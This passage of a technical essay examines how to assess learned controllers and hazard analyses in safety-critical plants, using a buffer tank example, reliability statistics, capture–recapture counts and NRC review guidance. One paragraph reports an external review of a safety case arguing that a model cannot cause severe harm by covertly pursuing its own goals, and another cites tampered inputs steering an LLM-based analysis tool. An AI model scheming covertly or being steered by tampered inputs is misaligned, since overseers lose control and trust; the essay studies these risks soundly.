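Treating each of a controller's roughly 300,000 decisions in 35 days as a trial gives a limit of one failure in 100,000 decisions, which is far too optimistic. Consecutive decisions respond to almost the same readings, so twelve decisions during one surge are closer to one trial than to twelve. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the effect of allowing for such links between tests. Under the most cautious assumptions, additional runs without failure can eventually reduce confidence, because a very long clean run may be a sign that the tests are repeating one another.

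The trials also have to resemble future operation, and a run in January and February contains no summer heat.

Someone must also recognise the failures and record what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a failure without its type, so a missed alarm and a false alarm look the same. It finds that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the logs cautiously. The tank's log would have to distinguish a valve that stayed shut in a surge from one that opened when it shouldn't have.

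### Retraining and the count

Under standard methods, retraining the controller resets the count to zero. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) states that these methods assume any change to a system or its use invalidates the earlier evidence. The count for the tank therefore also resets if the upstream unit raises its throughput, even if the controller is unchanged.

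Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues look for changes that allow some of the record to carry over, such as adding an independent safety monitor that can take the safe action itself. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Design errors are still possible, so cautious confidence in the new system starts no higher than the engineers' confidence that the change did no harm, however long the old record is. A cap on how far the tank's outlet valve can open would not qualify, because it could stop the controller from opening the valve fully when a surge requires it.

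Retraining doesn't qualify either, because new weights can fail where the old ones succeeded. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) measured this in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Updates raised the average score, but results changed reliably on 21 per cent of the test questions after a minor update and 28 per cent after a larger one, improving on some and worsening on others. A valve controller is a very different network, but its average score could also improve after retraining while new failures appear in a few cells of the hazard table.

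Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much a small doubt about a replacement can matter. Suppose the old system fails on a known share p_A of demands, and the engineers have confidence c that the new one is no worse. The expected failure probability of the new system can then be as high as

$$1 - c\,(1 - p_A)$$

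If the old controller failed once in 1,000 surges and the engineers are 95 per cent confident that the new one is no worse, the new controller's worst-case probability of failing in a surge is 5.1 per cent. Almost all of this comes from the 5 per cent doubt, because the new controller might always fail. One successful trial rules that out, and the worst case becomes a controller that fails less often. Evidence from before a change can therefore help most while experience with the new version is scarce, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) also found in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*. How much it helps depends on how strong the analysis of the change is.

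A good retraining procedure is weaker evidence that the next controller will be acceptable than it may seem. Under a formula from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. If a plant has retrained its controller three times and every version was acceptable, the observer should give the fourth an 80 per cent chance of being acceptable.

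### Adding what engineers already knew

The 3/n limit depends only on the trials. Bayesian methods also use earlier evidence, such as a proof or the quality of the development work, to set a prior probability, which they update as results come in.

Suppose engineers are 80 per cent sure that the tank controller never mishandles a surge, and think that otherwise it fails with probability q. After 20 successful trials, their confidence should be

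$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,(1-q)^{20}}$$

This is 97 per cent if q is one in ten, but only 83 per cent if q is one in 100. Twenty trials will usually expose a bad controller but miss a slightly flawed one, so in the second case nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993 about a system that should typically run for a million hours before failing. Someone willing to test it for only 1,000 hours must already be nearly convinced of the million-hour figure to be confident in it after the test.

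Few engineers can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only an 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

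This caution can require a lot of evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a system must handle to support a claim that it has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46.

| Failures so far | Demands needed, full uniform prior | Demands needed, partly specified prior |
|---|---|---|
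| 0 | 4,602 | about 39,000 to 47,000 |
| 1 | 9,229 | about 52,000 to 63,000 |

The uniform prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. The partly specified prior is consistent with it but fixes the probabilities of only three ranges, and most of the extra demands are needed because the rest is left unspecified. With some vaguer statements of the prior, no number of successes is enough after a single failure.

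The second row matters when a team retrains the controller after a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assuming that the repair changed nothing, is more cautious than restarting the count.

Prior evidence adds less if it comes from the same simulator as the trials, because both then share its errors.

### Counting the hazards that nobody listed

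Failure rates describe known kinds of failure. To estimate how many hazards an analysis has missed, analysts can use capture–recapture, a method for estimating animal populations. Biologists catch, tag and release some fish, then estimate the total from the share of a second catch that has tags.

Suppose two teams analyse a plant independently. The first finds 40 hazards, the second finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70 per cent. If it also found 70 per cent of all the hazards, its 35 imply a total of 50:

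$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 35}{28} = 50$$

Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different hazards, so about three are missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that a hazard found by one team is no easier for the other to find than one the first team missed. In practice, some hazards are obvious and others are obscure. Suppose two teams that never speak to each other analyse the same plant, which has 50 easy hazards and 50 hard ones. Each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy hazard and a 20 per cent chance of finding each hard one.

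| | Each team finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy hazards | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| 50 hard hazards | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Total | 50 | 34 | 34 |

The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 hazards. The teams have found 66, so they would conclude that they have missed about eight, when they have actually missed 34. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software, where separately written versions of a program tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

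Missing a whole category of hazards is worse. If neither team considers contaminants in the feed, the plant could have 20 more foam-related hazards without changing either team's list or the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high, which is safer than too low an estimate. This can happen when a HAZOP team and an STPA team are good at finding different hazards, so their lists overlap less than chance would predict.

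### Two contractors and their hazard logs

The method has been tried on real hazard analyses at least once. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, used it on the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard. Independent safety auditors matched the two lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. The second auditor did not see the first one's results.

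| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, only about one hazard appeared to be missing. Caseley and colleagues attribute the improvement to a maturing hazard identification process. However, the estimated total also fell by 20, and more careful searching doesn't reduce the number of hazards that exist. Changes to the designs, merged entries or the second auditor's way of matching probably account for part of the fall.

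Deciding whether two entries describe the same hazard takes judgement. The auditors treated "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" as the same hazard, but one contractor had three separate entries where the other had written only "human error". Each missed match lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. The estimate also gives every hazard equal weight. The contractors agreed on the severity of only 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed, and in two cases one rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic, partly because their designs differed.

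Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they could easily have missed the same things. Accident reports provide a check that doesn't depend on a second team. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Suokas, in which HAZOP identified 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor instead studied the completeness of a risk analysis while a chemical plant was being built and then operated.

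Software engineers have more experience with the method. Bell Labs used it on reviews of requirements and designs, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so the estimates could not be checked. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, therefore simulated inspections in which they knew the answer. The best of their six estimators was Chapman's, which corrects a bias in small samples:

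$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

For the teams with 40 and 35 hazards, the estimator gives 49.9, almost the same as the earlier estimate. El Emam and Laitenberger found that using it led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one. A review they cite found that inspections catch only 57 per cent of defects on average, so a second inspection could find many more.

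*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports less favourable results. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. These findings are compatible, because a rough estimate can justify another search, but an estimate from two teams that only one hazard is missing is a poor reason to stop searching.

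### The chance that the next event is new

Event records allow a different estimate that needs only one list. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it, and it uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If K₁ of the kinds in a record of n events occurred once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{K_1}{n}$$

To see why, take a kind of event with probability p. The chance that it is absent from n events and then turns up as the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it occurs exactly once somewhere in n + 1 events is n + 1 times as large, because the single occurrence could be in any of n + 1 positions. Adding up all the kinds gives

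$$P(\text{new}) = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n = \frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1 \text{ in } n+1 \text{ events}]}{n+1}$$

If the tank has had 60 upsets and six kinds of upset have happened only once, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the next upset will be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't show how many kinds remain unseen or how dangerous they are.

The estimate also depends heavily on how finely analysts divide the events. Liu and colleagues sorted the 43 digital control failures they found in US nuclear plants into nine cause categories, two of which contained a single event. This puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at 2/43, or about 5 per cent. But one of the categories is "other", so hardly anything could count as new. If analysts described every failure in enough detail to make all 43 different, the estimate would be 100 per cent. For checking a hazard analysis, it is sensible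 to count an event as a new kind if the analysis would need a new row or a new loss scenario to cover it.

Mixing events from different settings can also cause errors. *Forking* (2026), a paper on training language models, applied a version of the estimate to text that combined many contexts. The estimate closely followed the trend in new continuations but understated how common they were.

Developers of automated cars also need to know whether their test scenarios cover what happens on the road. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) proposes measures of coverage and tries them on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Coverage reaches 100 per cent under certain conditions, but the paper leaves the completeness of the driving data to future work. A Good–Turing estimate would address part of that gap. If 400 of the 200,000 scenarios were the only ones of their kind, about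 one new scenario in 500 would be unlike any collected so far. The estimate would apply only to driving on the same sort of roads.

### A language model as the second team

A second team is expensive, so a language model is an obvious candidate to write the second list. In 2024 Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced, to carry out STPA, first on a car's automatic emergency braking and then on one channel of the protection system in the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. For the reactor, they gave the model a dictionary to help it interpret the control diagram. This is a reasonable way to get better answers, but it also passes on the dictionary writers' view of the system, including its omissions.

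*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) compared a model with human experts on a narrower task. For each of 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five examples in the *STPA Handbook*, the model had to decide whether the hazard could lead to the loss. On a radiation therapy system, it found every link that the experts had marked but also reported too many false ones. In other examples, the paper identifies several real links that the experts had missed. This is encouraging, though the handbook has been public since 2018 and the model may have seen it in training. Linking two listed items is also much easier than thinking of a hazard that nobody has listed.

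*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of research on language models in safety engineering, reports that the models repeatedly miss rare hazards and produce generic or duplicate entries. Such entries push up a capture–recapture estimate of the total number of hazards, and the estimate is too low if human teams miss the same rare hazards as the model. If a human team lists 40 hazards and a model lists 60, of which 33 match, the estimate is about 73.

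| Model entries accepted as real | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67 | 72.7 | 5.7 |
| 36 | 43 | 43.6 | 0.6 |

The result depends on who decides which entries are real. If the human team decides, it may reject the hazards it did not think of.

*SAFARI* (2026), a larger comparison, tests several leading models on real hazard analyses from the car industry, including open-ended reasoning about hazards and ratings of their severity. Such benchmarks are useful for choosing an assistant, but a second analyst should not be judged by agreement with a human analysis. A model that reproduced the human team's 40 hazards exactly would get a perfect score, and the capture–recapture estimate of missed hazards would be zero even if the team had missed some.

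A better test would use plants where new hazards have been discovered since the original analysis. If the model finds hazards independently of the human team, it should find those the team missed about as often as those the team found. A model that finds 80 per cent of the hazards the team found but only 20 per cent of those the team missed can still add useful entries, but the overlap between the two lists is then a poor guide to how many hazards both have missed. The testers need events that the model can't have read about, which rules out EPRI's cooling pump because the transcript has been public for years. They should also give the model the original plant documents and hide the human team's list.

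The software around the model also needs checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on language models. It identified hazards including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved validation errors. Any measured independence would apply only to the version and instructions tested. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends stating in advance which changes to the model, its instructions or its use require a new assessment.

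## How reviewers judge whether a hazard analysis is complete enough

A reviewer has no full list of hazards to check a hazard analysis against, and statistical estimates of what is missing are too rough to show whether it is complete enough. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the NRC, accepts that nobody can prove an analysis complete, although a reviewer can show that a statement in it is false. Rebstock still thinks hazard analysis may be the only way to get adequate assurance about digital systems of more than trivial complexity.

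Reviewers therefore judge what they can see: how the analysts worked, what their model of the plant includes, what evidence supports the entries, and how much harm an omission could do. Rebstock gives great weight to the analysts' training and skill. Both are worth checking, but they are weak evidence by themselves. In EPRI's comparison, people with about 30 years of experience omitted the failed backplane.

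### The NRC's questions for reviewers

Rebstock found plenty of advice on performing a hazard analysis but very little on reviewing one. The main exception is the NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, or RIL-1101, from 2015. The NRC wrote it to support its staff's judgement in licensing reviews, starting with one design of small reactor, and drew on nine experts from outside the nuclear industry. At the buffer tank, the digital safety system would be the high-level trip, with the controller as part of the trip's surroundings, but most of the questions in RIL-1101 apply equally well to a controller.

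RIL-1101 relies on the concept of a hazard space, which is all the combinations of conditions in a given scenario that could degrade a safety function. Reviewers can't list everything in this space, but they can look for design decisions that shrink it. Suppose engineers feed the tank's controller five extra signals, each of which can be accurate or faulty. The 12 contexts become 12 × 2⁵ = 384, and the table's 48 cells become 1,536. A reviewer can object to signals the controller doesn't need without having found a hazard in the new cells. The number of cells is a poor measure of safety, though, because a second level gauge also doubles the table and could make the tank safer.

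The NRC's main questions translate to the tank roughly as follows.

| Question | What to look for at the tank |
|---|---|
| Does the method suit the system? | A method that covers unsafe commands from working equipment |
| Are the analysts competent? | Someone who understands the training, and someone who knows the tank |
| Did other people validate the result? | Outsiders with a different background who are free to disagree |
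| Does the analysis follow every dependency? | Power supplies, but also the simulator and the training data |
| Does it cover every mode of operation? | Startup, cleaning and the changes between modes |
| Did the analysts revise it after changes? | A new pass after retraining |

The NRC also lists ten ways a control action can go wrong, while STPA lists four. One of the NRC's ten is an action that is intermittent when it should be steady, such as chatter. This fits the outlet valve that swung open and shut when the level readings came late. An analyst could record that behavior in STPA's four columns, since each swing is an action given or stopped at the wrong time, but could also fill in all four without thinking of it.

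Analysts are supposed to repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards. This is a sensible way to check safeguards, because a new safeguard can introduce its own hazard. For example, a foam detector that shuts the tank's inlet on a false alarm could upset the unit upstream. The rule is less convincing as a way to decide when to stop, since a team that finds nothing new may have run out of ideas.

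RIL-1101 sets a modest criterion for completeness. The analysis should cover all *known* hazards and contributors, including lessons from experience, and the analysts should demonstrate a systematic approach. A list that omits foaming could pass if nobody had ever connected foaming with this kind of tank. Learned controllers have so little operating history that covering the known hazards is an even weaker requirement for them.

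One of the more practical recommendations is a hazard log where anyone on the project can enter a concern before it has been evaluated. Nobody may delete an entry, and closing one requires a recorded reason and a signature, so reviewers can see what the team rejected and why. If every entry turned out to be a real hazard, people probably censored their doubts before writing them down, though an empty log would worry me more.

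### Assumptions and dependencies

Every hazard analysis relies on assumptions, and the NRC wants each one written down with a task to validate it. If an assumption proves false, engineers have to work out what else it affects and repeat that part of the analysis.

RIL-1101 gives an example of how an assumption can fail unnoticed. A temperature changes by less than 1 degree per millisecond, and a sensor updates the stored reading every 10 milliseconds, so the stored reading is never more than 10 degrees out. These three statements may sit in different documents. If somebody fits a slower sensor, the third becomes false even though its text hasn't changed. At the tank, a surge adds 3 cubic metres a minute and the controller reads the level every ten seconds, so its reading is at most half a cubic metre behind. If the unit upstream starts producing surges twice as large, the reading can be a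 full cubic metre behind, and the error doubles in any entry that relied on it.

The NRC suggests runtime monitoring for assumptions that can change over time. The inflow meter can check the assumed size of a surge, but no instrument on the tank checks the assumption that the liquid isn't foaming. A reviewer should therefore ask which assumptions are unmonitored.

Dependencies are harder to review. If A depends on C and B depends on C, a fault in C can disable both, however separate A and B look. Independence also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. The controller may share nothing with the operators' display, and the display nothing with the trip, while the controller and the trip run off the same power supply. Reviewers therefore have to consider every pair, and n components have

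$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, or 45 for ten components. Redundancy can hide such links. RIL-1101 mentions a space system with four redundant computers, in which a diode in the connections between them failed in a way nobody had anticipated, and the four did not all sense the condition in the same way.

### Why RIL-1101 leaves out probabilities

Except for hardware, RIL-1101 doesn't ask reviewers to estimate how likely a hazard is or to grade its severity. The NRC's reason is that engineering mistakes, such as a misunderstood requirement, spread through a system along many paths, and nobody controls the variables well enough to identify them all. An earlier draft, NRC's *Technical basis to review hazard analysis of digital safety systems* (2014), gives further reasons. It treats the failure of any safety function as having the highest severity, and notes that plants may install the same platform,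 with its flaws, many times.

The argument from severity doesn't apply to the tank's controller, because the trip will usually stop a surge that the controller mishandles. The other argument does apply, because nobody can assign a probability to a variable nobody has thought of.

Some industry methods do account for risk. According to Rebstock, EPRI's HAZCADS combines STPA with fault trees, and a companion method, DRAM, adds reliability analysis to compare ways of reducing a vulnerability. These methods can help plant staff decide which entries deserve the most work. They don't help with omissions, because leaving a branch out of a fault tree in effect sets its probability to zero.

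### What NRC staff learned from trying STPA

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes six seminars and four workshops for about 60 of the agency's staff. Using STPA, the participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The lead author, John Thomas, was the STPA specialist from EPRI's blind test, so this was not an independent trial of the method.

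The participants wrote the part on next steps themselves, and they were more cautious there. They were most concerned about a safety system that lacks diverse designs and whose approval rests largely on a claim that STPA, or a similar method, has found all the significant hazards. They wanted an extra margin of safety because they lacked experience with such claims. They had no guidance for reviewing the claims and no criteria for the analysts' competence, and they suggested modeling such criteria on the licensing of reactor operators. Three identical copies of a trained network, with a hazard list as the main argument for their safety, would raise the same concern.

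In 2023 staff tried a longer exercise, described in *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024). A team with a facilitator analysed a digital reactor protection system over five months of weekly meetings, mostly using documents from a withdrawn reactor design. The documents were extensive but lacked information that STPA needs, especially about why operators do what they do.

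One entry in the team's table concerns a bypass that operators use during startup. Under "stopped too soon, applied too long", the analyst presumed that operators pause for certain checks before raising power, but had not found these checks or the reasons for them in the documents. A less careful analyst might have left the cell empty, and a reviewer would have read it as "no hazard". Analysts should mark which cells they judged safe and which they could not judge.

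Gutierrez and colleagues had not settled what applicants should submit for an STPA-based review and what the NRC could inspect or audit instead. For a learned controller, the same question would also apply to the reward function, the training data and the limits of the simulator.

### A safety case for the tank's hazard list

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, an argument for that claim and evidence for each step of the argument. A defeater is a doubt that could overturn a step, and a good safety case records the defeaters and the answers to them.

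*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers tested Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. They read the case separately before discussing it, worked out their own routes to severe harm, and then searched each step for defeaters. The subject is far from process control, but the same procedure would suit a hazard list.

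Google DeepMind had argued that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the best humans, because people under ordinary oversight can't cause it. The reviewers countered with two accidents, a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and an erroneous software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike crash alone is enough to put such a general claim in doubt.

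A safety case for the tank might claim that the hazard list includes every serious way version 7 of the controller can cause harm in steady production. The argument could have five steps.

| Step | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm comes only from overflowing or running dry | Plant safety study | A swinging valve trips the downstream unit |
| 2. Only level, inflow and the level sensor matter | HAZOP, log of past upsets | The liquid foams |
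| 3. The analysts judged all the cells correctly | Two separate judgements, simulated trials | Deposits have narrowed the real valve |
| 4. They found every cause of each unsafe action | Loss scenarios, injected signal faults | In training, every surge came with a rising level reading |
| 5. The controller and plant are the ones they studied | Checksum of the weights, change records | The upstream unit has raised its throughput |

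If all five steps are true, the claim follows, so a critic has to say which one is false. But small doubts add up. If a reviewer gives step i a probability of p_i, the claim is at least as probable as

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

With 95 per cent for each of the five steps, that guarantees only 75 per cent.

Measurement can settle the doubts about steps 3 and 5. Operators can open the valve wide and measure the flow, and they can check the inflow records for a change upstream. Settling the doubt about step 4 would take more work, because engineers would have to train a second controller on different surges. That would address only one flaw in the training.

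Steps 1 and 2 can't be closed in this way. The analysts can add the downstream unit and foaming to the list, but a reviewer can then ask about another hazard or variable. Studying past upsets and accidents at similar tanks, and using a second team, make it less likely that something important is missing. At some point the reviewer has to accept the remaining doubt or refuse approval, and that decision should depend on what would happen if the list were wrong.

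### Relying on the trip instead of the list

Bye proposes an arrangement in which an incomplete list would matter less. Engineers confine the learned controller to a limited set of inputs and outputs so that they can test it for its intended use, and conventional safety systems handle the consequences if it fails. The safety claim can then rest on those systems.

A reviewer can check whether the tank meets this description by replacing the controller, on paper or in simulation, with one that may do anything its limits allow. The reviewer wants the rule to still hold after this replacement, although the same result was a bad sign in a formal proof. If the trip prevents an overflow whatever the controller does, the reviewer doesn't need a full account of why the controller might not adjust the valve.

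The trip now has to cope with everything the analysts overlooked, and several omissions would defeat it.

| Omission | Why the trip doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The liquid foams | Foam can mislead both the gauge and the trip's switch |
| The gauge and the trip share a sensor or power supply | One fault disables both |
| Technicians bypass the trip for a test | Nothing stands behind the controller that day |
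| The controller empties the tank | The trip acts only on a high level |
| The valve keeps swinging | The downstream unit trips while the tank's level is normal |

The draft of RIL-1101 treats a safety system as an independent layer that takes no credit from other layers. For the tank, this means analysing the trip as if the controller did nothing useful, which fits Bye's proposal. It also means the trip needs its own careful hazard analysis.

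Frequent demands on the trip are another weakness. If the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, a controller that needs it once in ten years leads to an overflow every 10,000 years on average, but one that needs it 50 times a year leads to an overflow every 20 years. Both controllers have the same inputs, limits and trip. The safety claim therefore still depends on how the controller behaves, and a retrained version could change how often overflows happen without breaking any rule.

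The limits can also create hazards. Suppose engineers protect the downstream unit by letting the controller move the outlet valve by at most 5 percentage points every ten seconds. Opening it from 40 to 100 per cent then takes two minutes. If the surplus during a surge falls steadily over that time, from 3 cubic metres a minute to 1 with the narrowed valve, the tank gains 4 cubic metres. It gains another 2 in the next two minutes, so a five-minute surge would fill the 6 cubic metres of space after four minutes. If the valve had opened at once, the tank would have gained only 5 cubic metres over the whole surge.

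Bye leaves open what criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether there will be common-cause failures that nobody thinks of now. Even so, confinement makes sense for the tank, because engineers know much more about how level switches fail than about how trained networks fail. It is less attractive where the safe action is unclear. For instance, shutting the tank's inlet may only move the problem to the unit upstream.

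### What regulators ask of learned controllers

RIL-1101, which predates the current interest in AI, treats a safety system as analysable only if it behaves predictably and deterministically and people can understand it. A trained network with fixed weights can meet the first requirement, but the second is much harder to meet. Bye likewise thinks that emergency shutdown systems are not ready for AI.

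More recent positions call for different evidence. The regular validation that CISA advises helps to detect drift but doesn't test whether a hazard list is complete. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Bye asks whether there can be oversight without insight, a fair question given the telephone calls at Yokkaichi. Bye also cites the Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project, a "sandboxing" exercise, as a sign that nuclear regulators now discuss uses of AI that the industry would hardly mention a few years ago. This change in attitude doesn't yet establish how much evidence an applicant needs.

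The approaches differ most over retraining. Under RIL-1101, any change to an already analysed safety system starts a new review. By that standard, every new version of the Yokkaichi controller would have needed its own review. If the safety claim depended instead on conventional systems, reviewers could keep most of their earlier work. They would still have to confirm that the limits and the trip were unchanged, and count how often the new version triggered the trip.
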